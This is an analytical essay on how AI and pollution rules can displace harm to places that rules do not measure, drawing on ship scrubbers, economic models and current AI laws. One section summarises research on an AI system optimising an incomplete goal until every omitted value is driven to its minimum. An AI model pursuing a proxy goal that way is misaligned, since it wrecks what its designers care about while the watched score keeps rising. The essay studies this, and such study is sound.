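# When AI safety rules are met by moving harm to where the rule does not measure

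## Reducing harm and relocating it

When international rules cut the sulphur that ships may put into the air, many shipowners kept burning cheap high-sulphur fuel and fitted scrubbers, which spray water through the exhaust to wash out the sulphur. Many scrubbers discharge the dirty water into the sea. The owners comply with the rule and the air is cleaner, but some of the pollution is now in the water.

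This is a case of displacement, a rise in unmeasured harm caused by how companies or users respond to a rule. Measured harm is whatever an authority counts when it decides whether a company complies, and all other harm is unmeasured, however large. For the ships, the measured harm is sulphur in the air. Under an AI rule, it is sometimes a harm itself but more often a stand-in for one, such as a published risk assessment, a test result or an incident report.

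The scrubber causes a cross-media shift, which replaces one kind of harm with another. The name comes from pollution control, where air, water and land are the "media". Leakage moves harm to a place, product or provider that the rule does not cover, as when a factory moves across a border or a user goes to a less careful chatbot after another one refuses.

Some harm outside a rule is residual, meaning that the rule neither moved it there nor made it worse. The noise of ships' propellers, for example, is residual harm under a sulphur limit. Lawmakers may or may not want to extend a rule to cover such harm. The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems, so harm from military AI is residual unless the Act increases it, for instance by driving developers into defence work. An assessment of a rule should subtract displaced harm from the rule's benefits but not residual harm, which would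 exist without the rule.

Plain non-compliance is a separate problem. A captain who burns dirty fuel at night with no scrubber is causing the harm that the rule measures and hiding it. More inspectors would help with that, but they would do nothing about the water that legal scrubbers discharge.

There is also nothing wrong with a company choosing the cheapest method the law permits. Many rules leave the method open so that companies will do this. If low-sulphur fuel is cheaper than a scrubber, the owner buys the fuel, and the sulphur stays out of both the air and the sea. An owner who buys a scrubber may have equally innocent reasons, but the choice still displaces harm because the sulphur ends up in the sea.

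Purpose matters more for the related idea of avoision, which is conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It falls somewhere between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the word to the AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They count a behaviour as avoision only if it complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and makes economic sense for the company. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company adds a human reviewer to an automated tool and then argues that the tool no longer fits the Act's definition of an AI system. If the reviewer approves everything, people suffer the same harm as before, but the rule no longer covers it.

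Avoision and displacement often occur together, but either can happen alone. A company that relabels a harmless product to escape paperwork moves no harm. If regulators knowingly allowed scrubbers under a sulphur rule, a shipowner who fits one is not getting around the rule, but the ship still discharges dirty water into the sea.

### Compared with what?

The word "rise" in the definition needs a baseline. The right one is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the rule, but nobody can observe that directly.

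Yew and colleagues write that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that the rules did not cover. But plant breeders had been irradiating seeds since the late 1920s, decades before any such rules, so some of the irradiated varieties sold after the rules came in would have been sold anyway. Only the extra varieties, if there were any, count as displacement, and we can't identify them from a list of irradiated crops.

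For leakage there is a standard way to put a number on the problem. The leakage rate is the increase in harm outside the rule divided by the reduction inside it, with both measured against the counterfactual:

leakage rate = (outside with the rule − outside without it) ÷ (inside without the rule − inside with it)

Suppose a law requires large image-generation services to block sexual images of real people but exempts small services. The figures are invented monthly counts of abusive images.

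| | Covered services | Uncovered services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| A year later, with the law | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| A year later, had there been no law | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |

Abuse was growing everywhere, so the third row is the right baseline for judging the law. Against that baseline, the law prevented 600 images on covered services and caused 300 more on uncovered ones. The leakage rate is 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5, meaning that half the reduction on covered services was offset elsewhere. Comparing only the first two rows gives a fall of 400 on covered services and a rise of 400 elsewhere, which wrongly suggests that the leakage rate is 1 and the law is useless. If abuse had been falling for some other reason, the same comparison could make the law look more effective than it was.

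A rate above 1 would mean that the law increases total harm. The rate is negative when harm also decreases where the rule doesn't apply, for instance because a company builds one set of safeguards for the country that requires them and then uses it everywhere.

Counting images treats every image as equally bad. Net harm is the sum of measured and unmeasured harm, each weighted by the damage it does. If an image on an uncovered service does twice the damage, because nobody there answers takedown requests, then the 300 extra images count as 600 and the law has not reduced net harm, even though the leakage rate is still 0.5. Weights are unavoidable when harm shifts between media, because subtracting acid in the sea from sulphur in the air requires deciding how bad each is. People who agree about every measurement can still disagree about the weights, and so about whether the rule was worth having.

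Researchers have to estimate the bottom row of the table. They usually find places or companies that the rule did not apply to but that were otherwise on a similar path, and assume that the regulated ones would have followed them. This works well when there are many years of data from before the rule and the comparison group is unaffected by it. Leakage violates the second condition, because if harm moved into the comparison group, that group no longer shows what would have happened without the rule.

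### Three grades of evidence

Claims about displacement rest on three very different kinds of support, which are easy to confuse. An observed effect is a measured rise in harm that researchers have traced to a rule. Observed conduct is documented behaviour whose effect or cause nobody has measured. A prediction is an argument or model about what companies would do.

Suppose a company launches an AI product in the United States some months before it launches in Europe. The dates are on record, so the conduct is observed, but calling it displacement would mean guessing at both the cause and the effect. The company might have been waiting for translations, and nobody has counted any harm to the Americans who had the product first.

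Pollution control has many observed effects. Authorities have metered chimneys, rivers and air for decades, and rules have often been strict in one place and lax in the next, so researchers can compare the results. There is little such evidence on AI regulation so far. Many of the harms are not measured, few companies published comparable figures before the rules arrived, and most of the rules are new. In 2025 Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act, so they presented their cases as hypotheses, supported where possible by current observations and otherwise by precedents from other fields.

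Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, holds that regulation "often displaces rather than eliminates harm" and calls this a predictable failure of risk-based AI rules, which sort systems into risk categories and set duties for each. Paz argues that companies learn where the categories lie and build around them. They may split a high-risk system into modules, move functions to another organisation or country, or pass the risk to customers. This is plausible, and there are precedents outside AI. But Paz offers no measured case, so the claim is a prediction, and the argument does not justify "often". Paz adds that displaced harm tends to escape conventional monitoring. If so, a lack of data does not show whether harm has moved. Settling the question requires measuring harm outside the rule's scope as well as inside it.

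Evidence from pollution rules is useful for AI mostly because it shows which kinds of rule have led companies to move harm, and by what routes. It cannot be used to estimate how much harm would move under AI rules. A leakage rate for cement, for example, cannot be applied to chatbots, because a user may be able to switch suppliers in a few seconds.

### The AI rules in force and on the way

The dates of the main AI laws also limit what anyone can know about their effects. Several have hardly begun to apply.

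The broadest of these rules is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It assigns duties by role. A provider puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its own work. Providers have most of the duties. The Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they sell into it or if people there use their systems' output.

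The Act places its strictest duties for AI systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include systems for sensitive uses and AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of sensitive uses. The duties address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weakness against attack and lack of transparency.

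None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for the sensitive uses on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers said they delayed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the national authorities. Until the end of 2027, then, the only evidence about the effects of the high-risk duties can be predictions and conduct in anticipation of them.

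The European Union's Omnibus also spells out the rules for high-risk systems that are already on sale when the duties start. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before that date, it can keep selling more units with no new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change brings the full duties. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, even where a change would make the system safer. That they will act on this incentive is so far only a prediction.

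The Act has a separate part for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and underlie products such as chatbots. Providers must document these models, give information to the companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

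A smaller set of general-purpose models counts as carrying systemic risk, meaning that a failure or misuse could do damage on a very large scale. Their providers must also test for such risks, reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act identifies these models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The threshold lawmakers set in 2024 is 10^25 operations. This number is a stand-in for how dangerous a model may be, and companies can plan around it.

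California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates developers of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Center Forward (2026), a US policy group, developers must publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and report incidents, and employees who speak up have legal protection. California can therefore check most directly whether a company has published and reported what it should. Publishing and reporting are proxies for safety, and a company can do both without its models doing less harm.

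New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to write detailed rules under it. According to Davis Polk, another law firm, all developers of frontier models have obligations under the act, but only "large frontier developers" must write, publish and follow a full safety framework.

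The line between those tiers changed before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an earlier version defined a large developer by compute. The final version uses revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, as SB 53 does. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million and a later one at most $3 million. A developer with a very powerful model but little revenue now falls in the lighter tier in both states.

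The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Congress had enacted no law giving broad authority to regulate AI, and that remains true. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills before Congress as of 4 December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The strictest, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models before release and also before internal use, meaning a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it.

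Voluntary arrangements take the place of a statute. President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June. According to Fortune (2026), the White House described it as a process for frontier developers to voluntarily share advanced cyber models with the government. On 29 September the president and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on a safety accord that includes independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding and reports that the companies have until the end of December to hire outside auditors.

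The arrangement may be less voluntary than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim and colleagues remark that a licensing bill now before the Senate would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the administration reportedly finished a framework for "covered frontier models" in early August and declined to publish it. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which harms the government is checking for, and therefore which ones a company could move to where the government does not check.

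## Why a narrow rule makes moving harm pay

A company has no reason to move harm until a rule makes that harm expensive in one place and leaves it cheap in another. For example, a factory that can release its waste into the air or a river will use its chimney when there are no rules, because that is free. A rule that covers only the chimney makes releasing waste into the air expensive, while the river costs the same as before.

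Economists treat this as a change in relative prices, even when the factory isn't charged for its emissions. *Regulation-induced pollution substitution* (Gibson, 2016) models air and water emissions as two inputs to production, alongside a third that stands for labour, land and equipment. A rule makes air emissions more expensive because the plant has to run equipment to limit them and risks action by the regulator if it doesn't. A cap also sets an implicit price. If the law limits a plant to 40 tonnes, the price is whatever the plant would pay for permission to release one more. The model predicts that water pollution rises relative to air pollution whether the rule is a price or a cap.

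When the price of air emissions goes up, the factory can make less of its product, clean up by destroying the waste or changing the process to produce less of it, or put the waste in the river. Only the last is displacement, and a factory may do all three at once. The other outlet need not be a place. For instance, a company that develops an AI model can leave safety work to the businesses that build on it.

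Cleaning up usually costs money every day, which gives a plant one reason to send its waste to the river instead. If a filter cost nothing to run once the plant had bought it, the plant would have no reason to look for another outlet. But Gibson notes that running costs come to between 33% and 100% of the capital cost for most control equipment. Similarly, an AI company that pays human reviewers for each case should have more to gain by sending cases elsewhere than one that has trained a reliable safeguard into its model, because the trained safeguard can be extended to another million users for almost nothing.

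Releasing pollution into a river is often cheap because water law also has gaps. Gibson's data cover 689 toxic chemicals that US plants had to report, but the priority list under the Clean Water Act had only 126.

### One hundred units of waste

Suppose a factory produces 100 units of waste and sends all of it up the chimney. A new rule caps air emissions at 40 units. Destroying a unit costs 5, while piping it into the river, which no rule covers, costs 2. The factory pipes the other 60 units into the river for 120 instead of destroying them for 300, and its measured air emissions fall by 60%.

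Whether total damage has also fallen depends on how much damage each unit does in the river. If a unit does damage of 10 in the air and 4 in the water, total damage drops from 1,000 to 640, a real gain but smaller than one would infer from the meter. If it does 12 in the water instead, total damage rises to 1,120, though the inspector's reading is the same.

| | Air | Water | Cost to factory | Total damage if water damage is 4 | Total damage if water damage is 12 |
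|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cap on air, river free | 40 | 60 | 120 | 640 | 1,120 |
| Cap on air, charge above 3 on river | 40 | 0 | 300 | 400 | 400 |

The last row shows the effect of a charge on river discharges. Once the charge is above 3, piping a unit costs more than 5, so the factory destroys the waste and never pays the charge. Damage falls to 400.

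Even where the river is fairly robust and each unit does damage of 4, piping is the wrong choice for society. The piping cost of 2 and the damage add up to 6, while destroying the unit would cost 5. But if a unit did damage of only 1 in the river, piping would be the better choice, and a sensible lawmaker would accept the displacement. A charge equal to the damage leads the factory to the right decision in both cases. Gibson describes the optimal policy in general as a price on every medium and location equal to the damage done there, but concedes that it might not be feasible.

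Closing the second outlet can also cause a loss that the table leaves out. Suppose the factory earns 4 on the production behind each unit of waste. If the river is open, the factory pays 2 to pipe the unit there and still makes a profit. If the river is closed, destroying a unit costs more than the production earns, so the factory cuts output by 60% instead. Damage still falls to 400, but customers lose the goods. An AI company in the same position might withdraw a product.

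The plant in the example either pipes every unit or destroys every unit because the cost per unit of each method stays constant. In real plants, the first units are usually the cheapest to deal with by any method, so plants tend to mix methods.

### When the rule still helps

The two versions of the river differ only in how the damage compares, and the comparison generalises. Suppose a rule removes some harm from the regulated outlet and a certain share of it reappears in the unregulated one. Then net harm falls only if

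share moved × damage per unit where it lands < damage per unit where it came from

In the factory example the share is 1, because every unit that left the air went into the water, so the rule helps as long as a unit does less than 10 in damage there. If the factory had piped half of the 60 units into the water and destroyed the rest, the limit would have been 20. The share moved is the leakage rate from the image generator example, but here the calculation also covers a move between media. In that example, the law did not reduce net harm because the share moved was a half and the harm per unit was two after the move against one before, which made the two sides of the condition equal.

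The condition treats the damage per unit as fixed, but it may rise as the total grows. A river that can absorb the waste from one factory may not be able to absorb the waste from thirty, and a rule that applies to all thirty leads them to start dumping there at about the same time.

For most AI rules, nobody knows what share of the harm moves elsewhere or how much damage it does there. Drafters can still be sure that displacement cannot make a rule worse than no rule if each unit of harm removed creates at most one unit elsewhere, and that unit does no more damage there. The danger is that harm moves to where it does more damage, such as a service with no safeguards or a group of people less able to protect themselves.

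### Telling a shift from a slowdown

Two outlets for pollution are substitutes if raising the price of one makes a firm use the other more, and complements if it makes the firm use the other less. Displacement happens only between substitutes. It is hard to tell from emissions data whether two outlets are substitutes or complements, because a rule also makes production more expensive, and a firm that produces less pollutes less through every outlet.

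Suppose a plant releases 100 units of pollution into the air and 50 into the water. After a rule limits air pollution, the plant halves its output and releases 30 units into the air and 45 into the water. At that output, its old methods would have released 50 and 25. Water pollution has fallen, but it is 20 units higher than it would have been with the old methods, which suggests that some pollution has moved from air to water.

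Dividing water emissions by air emissions avoids this problem. If a plant only halves its output, both numbers halve and the ratio stays at 0.5. In this plant the ratio has risen to 1.5, so the methods must have changed. Gibson derives the result for any firm whose total cost is a function of output multiplied by a function of input prices. The amount of each pollutant is then the output function times a factor that depends only on prices, so the output function cancels in the division. The assumption would fail if a plant cut production by closing its cleanest line first, because the mix of pollutants would then change with output alone.

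The elasticity of substitution puts a number on the shift. It is the percentage by which the ratio of water to air emissions rises when the price of air emissions rises by 1% relative to the price of water emissions. If the elasticity is the same at all prices, the relationship is

water ÷ air = k × (price of air ÷ price of water)^σ

where σ is the elasticity and k is a constant that depends on the plant's technology. If σ is 2, doubling the relative price of air emissions quadruples the ratio. If σ is 0.5, the ratio rises by about 41%, and if σ is zero it doesn't move.

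A plant's ratio of water to air pollution can rise without any harm moving to the water. If a plant with 100 units of air waste and 50 of river discharge burns 60 units of the air waste in a new incinerator, its ratio goes from 0.5 to 1.25, but the river is no worse off. Gibson would count this as net substitution, a rise in water pollution relative to air pollution after setting aside the change in output. Displacement also requires gross substitution, a rise in total water pollution, because the harm to the river depends on how much goes into it. Gibson estimates both and finds that regulated US plants roughly doubled their water emissions.

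A comparable test for AI would need counts of a regulated harm and an unregulated one from the same company over several years, along with a measure of how much people used its products.

### Workers paid for one task out of several

A factory can move harm by sending waste into a river. A company can also do so by neglect, if a rule makes its staff focus on one problem and they stop working on another. The standard model of this neglect comes from the economics of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them.

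Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, which a school also wants. In the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort on one may make effort on the other more tiring. A bonus for test scores then leads the teacher to put more effort into basic skills and less into teaching pupils to think.

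Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus in this case depends on the value of extra effort on basic skills minus the value of the effort on thinking that it displaces. If each extra hour on basics displaces half an hour on thinking, the school should pay a bonus only when an hour on basics is worth more than half an hour on thinking. This condition has the same form as the one for net harm, with neglected lessons in place of a polluted river. When it isn't met, the school should pay a flat salary, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

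The result is more extreme when the worker's fatigue depends only on total hours, however they are divided between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this version to a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is hard to measure. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor neglect detail entirely. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract has no bonus for punctuality.

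For a regulator, this seems to suggest that a narrow rule can be worse than none. But the argument assumes that the worker does a reasonable job for a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point and, within that range, will divide their time as the employer prefers. A factory owner with no pollution rule to follow has no such inclination to keep the air clean. AI companies are somewhere in between, since several had safety teams before any law required them. If a company already spreads its safety effort sensibly over many risks, a rule that rewards work on one of them can do damage by diverting effort from the others, but a company that was doing little has little effort to divert.

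The model's prediction also depends on effort being scarce. When work on one task doesn't make work on another any harder, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer can set each bonus separately. An AI company doesn't need to take safety researchers off other projects if it can hire another ten at the going rate, but it does need to if it cannot find ten more or has to pass a new test by next month. When work on each of two tasks makes the other easier, the best bonus in the model is stronger than either task would justify alone. A company that builds good tools for testing its AI models against one danger may spend less on testing for the next.

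Holmstrom and Milgrom support the theory with patterns in how companies hire and pay. For instance, electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where a seller's performance was hard to measure, and to use independent agents elsewhere. This fits the model, but it is evidence about contracts and does not measure whether effort moved from one task to another.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the same approach to AI benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. The benchmark is the bonus scheme and the developer is the worker. The loss from a badly designed benchmark depends on how well each question matches what society values, how easily developers can improve on it and how much scores vary by chance. Most benchmarks average all the questions, so progress on an easy, unimportant question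 earns as much credit as progress on a hard one that matters. That is a concern for rules that use test results as a stand-in for safety.

### Goals that leave something out

A worker gets tired, which limits how far effort can shift. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers an AI system that has no such limit and pursues a written goal indefinitely. The goal mentions only some of the things people care about.

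Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The designer gives the system a goal that includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on any state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise one that the goal includes, and score higher, so it would not yet have settled.

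One of their examples is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. At first this helps because both were low, and total value rises to 20 when all four reach 5. But the system keeps going, and if attributes can't go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the others. Total value is then 14.1, less than at the start. The score the designers watch, revenue plus engagement, has risen throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

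Reaching a minimum might be tolerable. To show that total value eventually falls below any given level, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and pushing any attribute to an extreme must lead to a world that is either impossible or bad. The second condition holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns and giving up the others does increasing harm.

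Companies mostly won't maximise the safety figure a rule measures. Many rules have a pass mark, and a company that has reached it stops, so the theorem about endless optimisation does not apply to that figure. Companies do keep maximising profit. If the theorem is applied to profit instead, a safety rule adds one harm to the list of things a company has to take into account, but other harms are still missing. The theorem holds for any list with something missing, so it still applies after the rule is added.

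The system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives omitted attributes a weight of zero, but real companies give some weight to harms that no rule mentions, because customers complain, victims sue and employees resign. How closely an AI company resembles the system depends on how visible the unregulated harm is. A chatbot that insults its users will cost the company money with or without a rule, but a slow effect on the quality of public debate probably won't. The model also leaves out new techniques. If one improves two attributes at once, there may be no trade-off to exploit for some time.

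They also show two ways to avoid this result. If the system has to keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, gains on the stated goal are real gains, though they acknowledge that this is difficult when the list of attributes is long and partly unknown. Or people can revise the goal at regular intervals so that it names the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement over each interval if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. Legislators would find the last condition hard to meet. By the time the EU's postponed high-risk duties apply, companies will have replaced the models that lawmakers had in mind.

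### When cutting one harm cuts another

In the cases so far, reducing one harm has increased another, but a rule can also reduce harms it doesn't target. *Co-Benefits and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2020) calls gains outside a rule's intended target co-benefits, and losses co-costs. The United States began to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations under a 1990 law to reduce acid rain. Most of the benefits that economists have since put a money value on came from fewer deaths, because sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that people breathe in. An example of a co-cost is the increase in air pollution from fishmeal plants caused by a law to limit overfishing.

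Aldy and colleagues examined the official estimates for major US air quality rules from 1997 to 2019. In half of the cases, the estimated benefits exceeded the costs only when co-benefits were counted. These estimates are mostly predictions, because agencies produce them when they make a rule, but they show that side effects can be as important as the target.

A cost function in Ambec and Coria (2011), in *Prices vs Quantities with Multiple Pollutants*, covers both directions. Leaving out a term for costs that the regulator cannot observe, a firm that cuts two pollutants by q₁ and q₂ pays

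cost = m·q₁²/2 + m·q₂²/2 + ω·q₁·q₂

Here m sets how quickly cutting each pollutant becomes more expensive, and ω links the costs of cutting the two. When ω is positive, cutting one pollutant makes the other more expensive to cut, so they are substitutes. When ω is negative, they are complements. If m is 2, ω is −1 and a rule requires a cut of 10 in the first pollutant only, the cheapest plan also cuts the second by 5. Ambec and Coria consider only reductions, but if the formula also holds for increases, changing ω to +1 makes the cheapest plan raise the second pollutant by 5. The share moved is then ω ÷ m, or one half, which can be used directly in the condition for net harm.

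The sign of ω often depends on the method a firm picks. According to Ambec and Coria, a power company that switches from coal to gas cuts both carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Switching from gas to biomass may cut carbon dioxide but increase nitrogen oxides. A rule on carbon dioxide alone permits either switch. An AI company might likewise respond to a rule about foreign spies by protecting its models better against all thieves, or by moving guards from one building to another.

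The outcome also depends on how the second pollutant is regulated. Fullerton and Karney (2018), in *Multiple Pollutants, Co-Benefits, and Suboptimal Environmental Policies*, model a tax increase on one pollutant while the other faces either a tax or a fixed number of tradable permits. They find that a co-benefit can arise only with the tax. With permits, a power station that emits less sulphur dioxide sells its spare permits and someone else uses them, so the total stays the same. A binding cap on the second pollutant should block displacement for the same reason, at least among the companies it covers.

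When the second pollutant is taxed, the co-benefit can be positive or negative, depending on whether the two pollutants are substitutes or complements and whether the existing tax is above or below the damage the second one does. If that tax is too high, companies spend more to avoid the pollutant than the harm it would do to society, so cutting it further is a net loss. In Fullerton and Karney's illustration of a carbon tax on US electricity, the co-benefits from sulphur dioxide exceed the direct benefits for plausible values.

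## From air to water: ship scrubbers and factory emissions

In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. The limit is 0.1% in emission control areas, which are coastal waters with stricter air rules. Both figures appear in the *Scrubber Wash Ban Proposal* by Portland Cruise Control, a Maine group that wants cruise ships to stop discharging scrubber water in port.

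The IMO lets ships keep burning high-sulphur fuel if a scrubber removes enough sulphur from the exhaust. Its guidelines also set criteria for the water that scrubbers discharge, but marine scientists consider the discharge harmful even from ships that meet them.

The seawater sprayed through the exhaust absorbs sulphur compounds, which make it acidic, and picks up heavy metals and toxic organic compounds, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Millions in costs due to discharge of scrubber water*. In open-loop scrubbers, the most common type, the water passes through once and goes back into the sea. *From viewpoint to policy* (2025), published by ICES, an intergovernmental marine science body, puts the water's pH at around 3, roughly that of vinegar. Normal seawater is slightly alkaline, at about 8.

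The organic compounds include polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), some of which cause cancer. According to Chalmers, ships discharge more than 200 million cubic metres of scrubber water into the Baltic each year, which accounts for up to 9% of the emissions of certain carcinogenic PAHs there. *Pollution from shipping activities*, from OSPAR, the body through which fifteen governments and the European Union protect the north-east Atlantic, describes severe effects on organisms near the bottom of the food web, even at low concentrations.

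How much of this is displacement depends on the baseline. Compared with no rule, the limit has moved pollutants from the funnel to the sea. Compared with a limit that allowed no scrubbers, the result is worse, because much of the pollution could have been avoided. Anna Lunde Hermansson, a researcher at Chalmers, points out that without scrubbers no ship would be allowed to run today on heavy fuel oil, the residue left after a refinery has taken out the lighter products.

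The cause is unusually clear here because a scrubber's only use to a shipowner is to meet a sulphur limit. The rise in discharges is therefore an observed effect of the limit, although the estimates of the damage come from models.

### Who buys a scrubber

Chalmers put the number of ships with scrubbers at about 5,000 in 2024. These ships made up 5% of the world fleet but accounted for about a quarter of global demand for heavy fuel oil.

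The gap between those two percentages comes from how quickly a scrubber pays for itself. Suppose a scrubber costs 4 million euros to buy and install, and cheap fuel saves 200 euros a tonne. A ship that burns 10,000 tonnes a year recovers the cost in two years, while one that burns 1,000 tonnes needs twenty. The owners whose ships pollute most therefore have the strongest financial reason to move that pollution from air to water. Counting the companies that use an exception can badly understate the harm it allows, and the same could happen with an exception in an AI law if the largest providers used it.

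Lunde Hermansson, Hassellöv and colleagues (2024), in *Strong economic incentives of ship scrubbers promoting pollution*, made this calculation for more than 3,800 real ships. They simulated the ships' activity, applied actual fuel prices and subtracted the cost of installing and running the scrubbers. By the end of 2022, 51% of the ships had broken even, and the fleet had a combined surplus of 4.7 billion euros. More than 95% of the ships with the most common scrubber systems break even within five years of installation.

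They also estimated the cost of the damage in the Baltic from 2014 to 2022 at more than 680 million euros, using models of what people would pay to keep the sea from deteriorating. The researchers regard this as an underestimate, partly because it leaves out oil spills from ships that would not carry heavy fuel without scrubbers. One such ship, the Marco Polo, ran aground and leaked oil off southern Sweden in 2023.

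Subtracting the 680 million in damage from the 4.7 billion surplus would be wrong because the damage figure covers one small sea and the surplus covers ships worldwide. Neither figure includes the health benefits of cleaner air. The figures show that owners gain from a method whose costs fall on other people, but not whether the sulphur limit has reduced harm overall.

Shipping companies say that a ban would punish them for buying scrubbers in good faith to comply with the rules. Lunde Hermansson replies that most of them have already recovered their money. That was barely true at the end of 2022, when 49% had not, but if the five-year figure is right, almost all open-loop scrubbers fitted by 2021 have now paid for themselves. The companies' argument is therefore weaker than it was, though it still has some force for recent buyers.

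### Closing the second outlet

Governments have responded with local rules that vary from place to place. Denmark, Finland and Sweden banned discharges from open-loop scrubbers on 1 July 2025. The bans cover their territorial waters, including in the Baltic, out to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast, according to *Ban on discharge of water from open loop EGCSS in coastal waters* by DNV, a company that certifies ships.

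A closed-loop scrubber reuses its water several times, and the crew usually has to add a chemical such as sodium hydroxide to keep it working. The scrubber releases a small amount of water as it runs, unless the ship stores that water for disposal on land. Seas At Risk, a coalition of environmental groups, notes that these scrubbers produce less but more concentrated waste. The Nordic bans will extend to closed-loop scrubbers in 2029.

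On 26 June 2025, OSPAR's members agreed on a wider ban, under which each country must prohibit open-loop discharges by 1 July 2027 and all scrubber discharges by 1 July 2029. Seas At Risk gave January 2029 as the date for closed-loop scrubbers, while DNV gave 1 July 2029. The decision's English text, in Officiële Bekendmakingen's *Verdrag inzake de bescherming van het mariene milieu*, a Dutch government publication, confirms the July date.

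The decision took effect on 13 January 2026, but it has gaps. A country may postpone either ban by up to three years if it explains why, so the last discharges might not stop until 2032. Warships are exempt, and the bans cover only ports and internal waters, not the whole 12-mile zone. Seas At Risk reports that most OSPAR states wanted to cover the full zone but could not get everyone to agree. By 2027, OSPAR will consider extending the bans to the full zone.

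Spain approved a decree on 17 November 2026 that bans discharges from every type of scrubber from 1 July 2027, two years before the OSPAR date for closed-loop systems. Ship & Bunker's *Spain to Ban Discharges from All Scrubber Types from July 2027* (2026) reports that the decree applies to civilian ships of any flag and replaces separate rules in ports such as Algeciras and Barcelona. Owners can keep their scrubbers, but in the regulated areas they must hold the dirty water on board or switch to low-sulphur fuel.

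A ship that switches fuel in port can restart its scrubber once it leaves the regulated area, so some of the discharge that the bans prevent will probably reappear farther out, although nobody seems to have measured this. That could still be an improvement, because ports and coastal waters are often polluted already and a tonne of scrubber water may well do less damage in the open ocean.

The air rules are about to make scrubbers more attractive in the same region. DNV's *IMO MEPC 84* reports that the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee made the north-east Atlantic an emission control area at its meeting in April and May 2026. From September 2028, the 0.1% sulphur limit will apply there up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. In late 2026 Ship & Bunker listed very-low-sulphur fuel oil, which meets the 0.5% limit, at $831 a tonne in Singapore. Marine gas oil, which ships commonly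 burn to meet the 0.1% limit, cost $1,140. An owner with a scrubber can avoid buying either fuel and will save more per tonne once the stricter limit applies. Unless OSPAR extends its ban, the air limit will cover a far larger area than the water rule.

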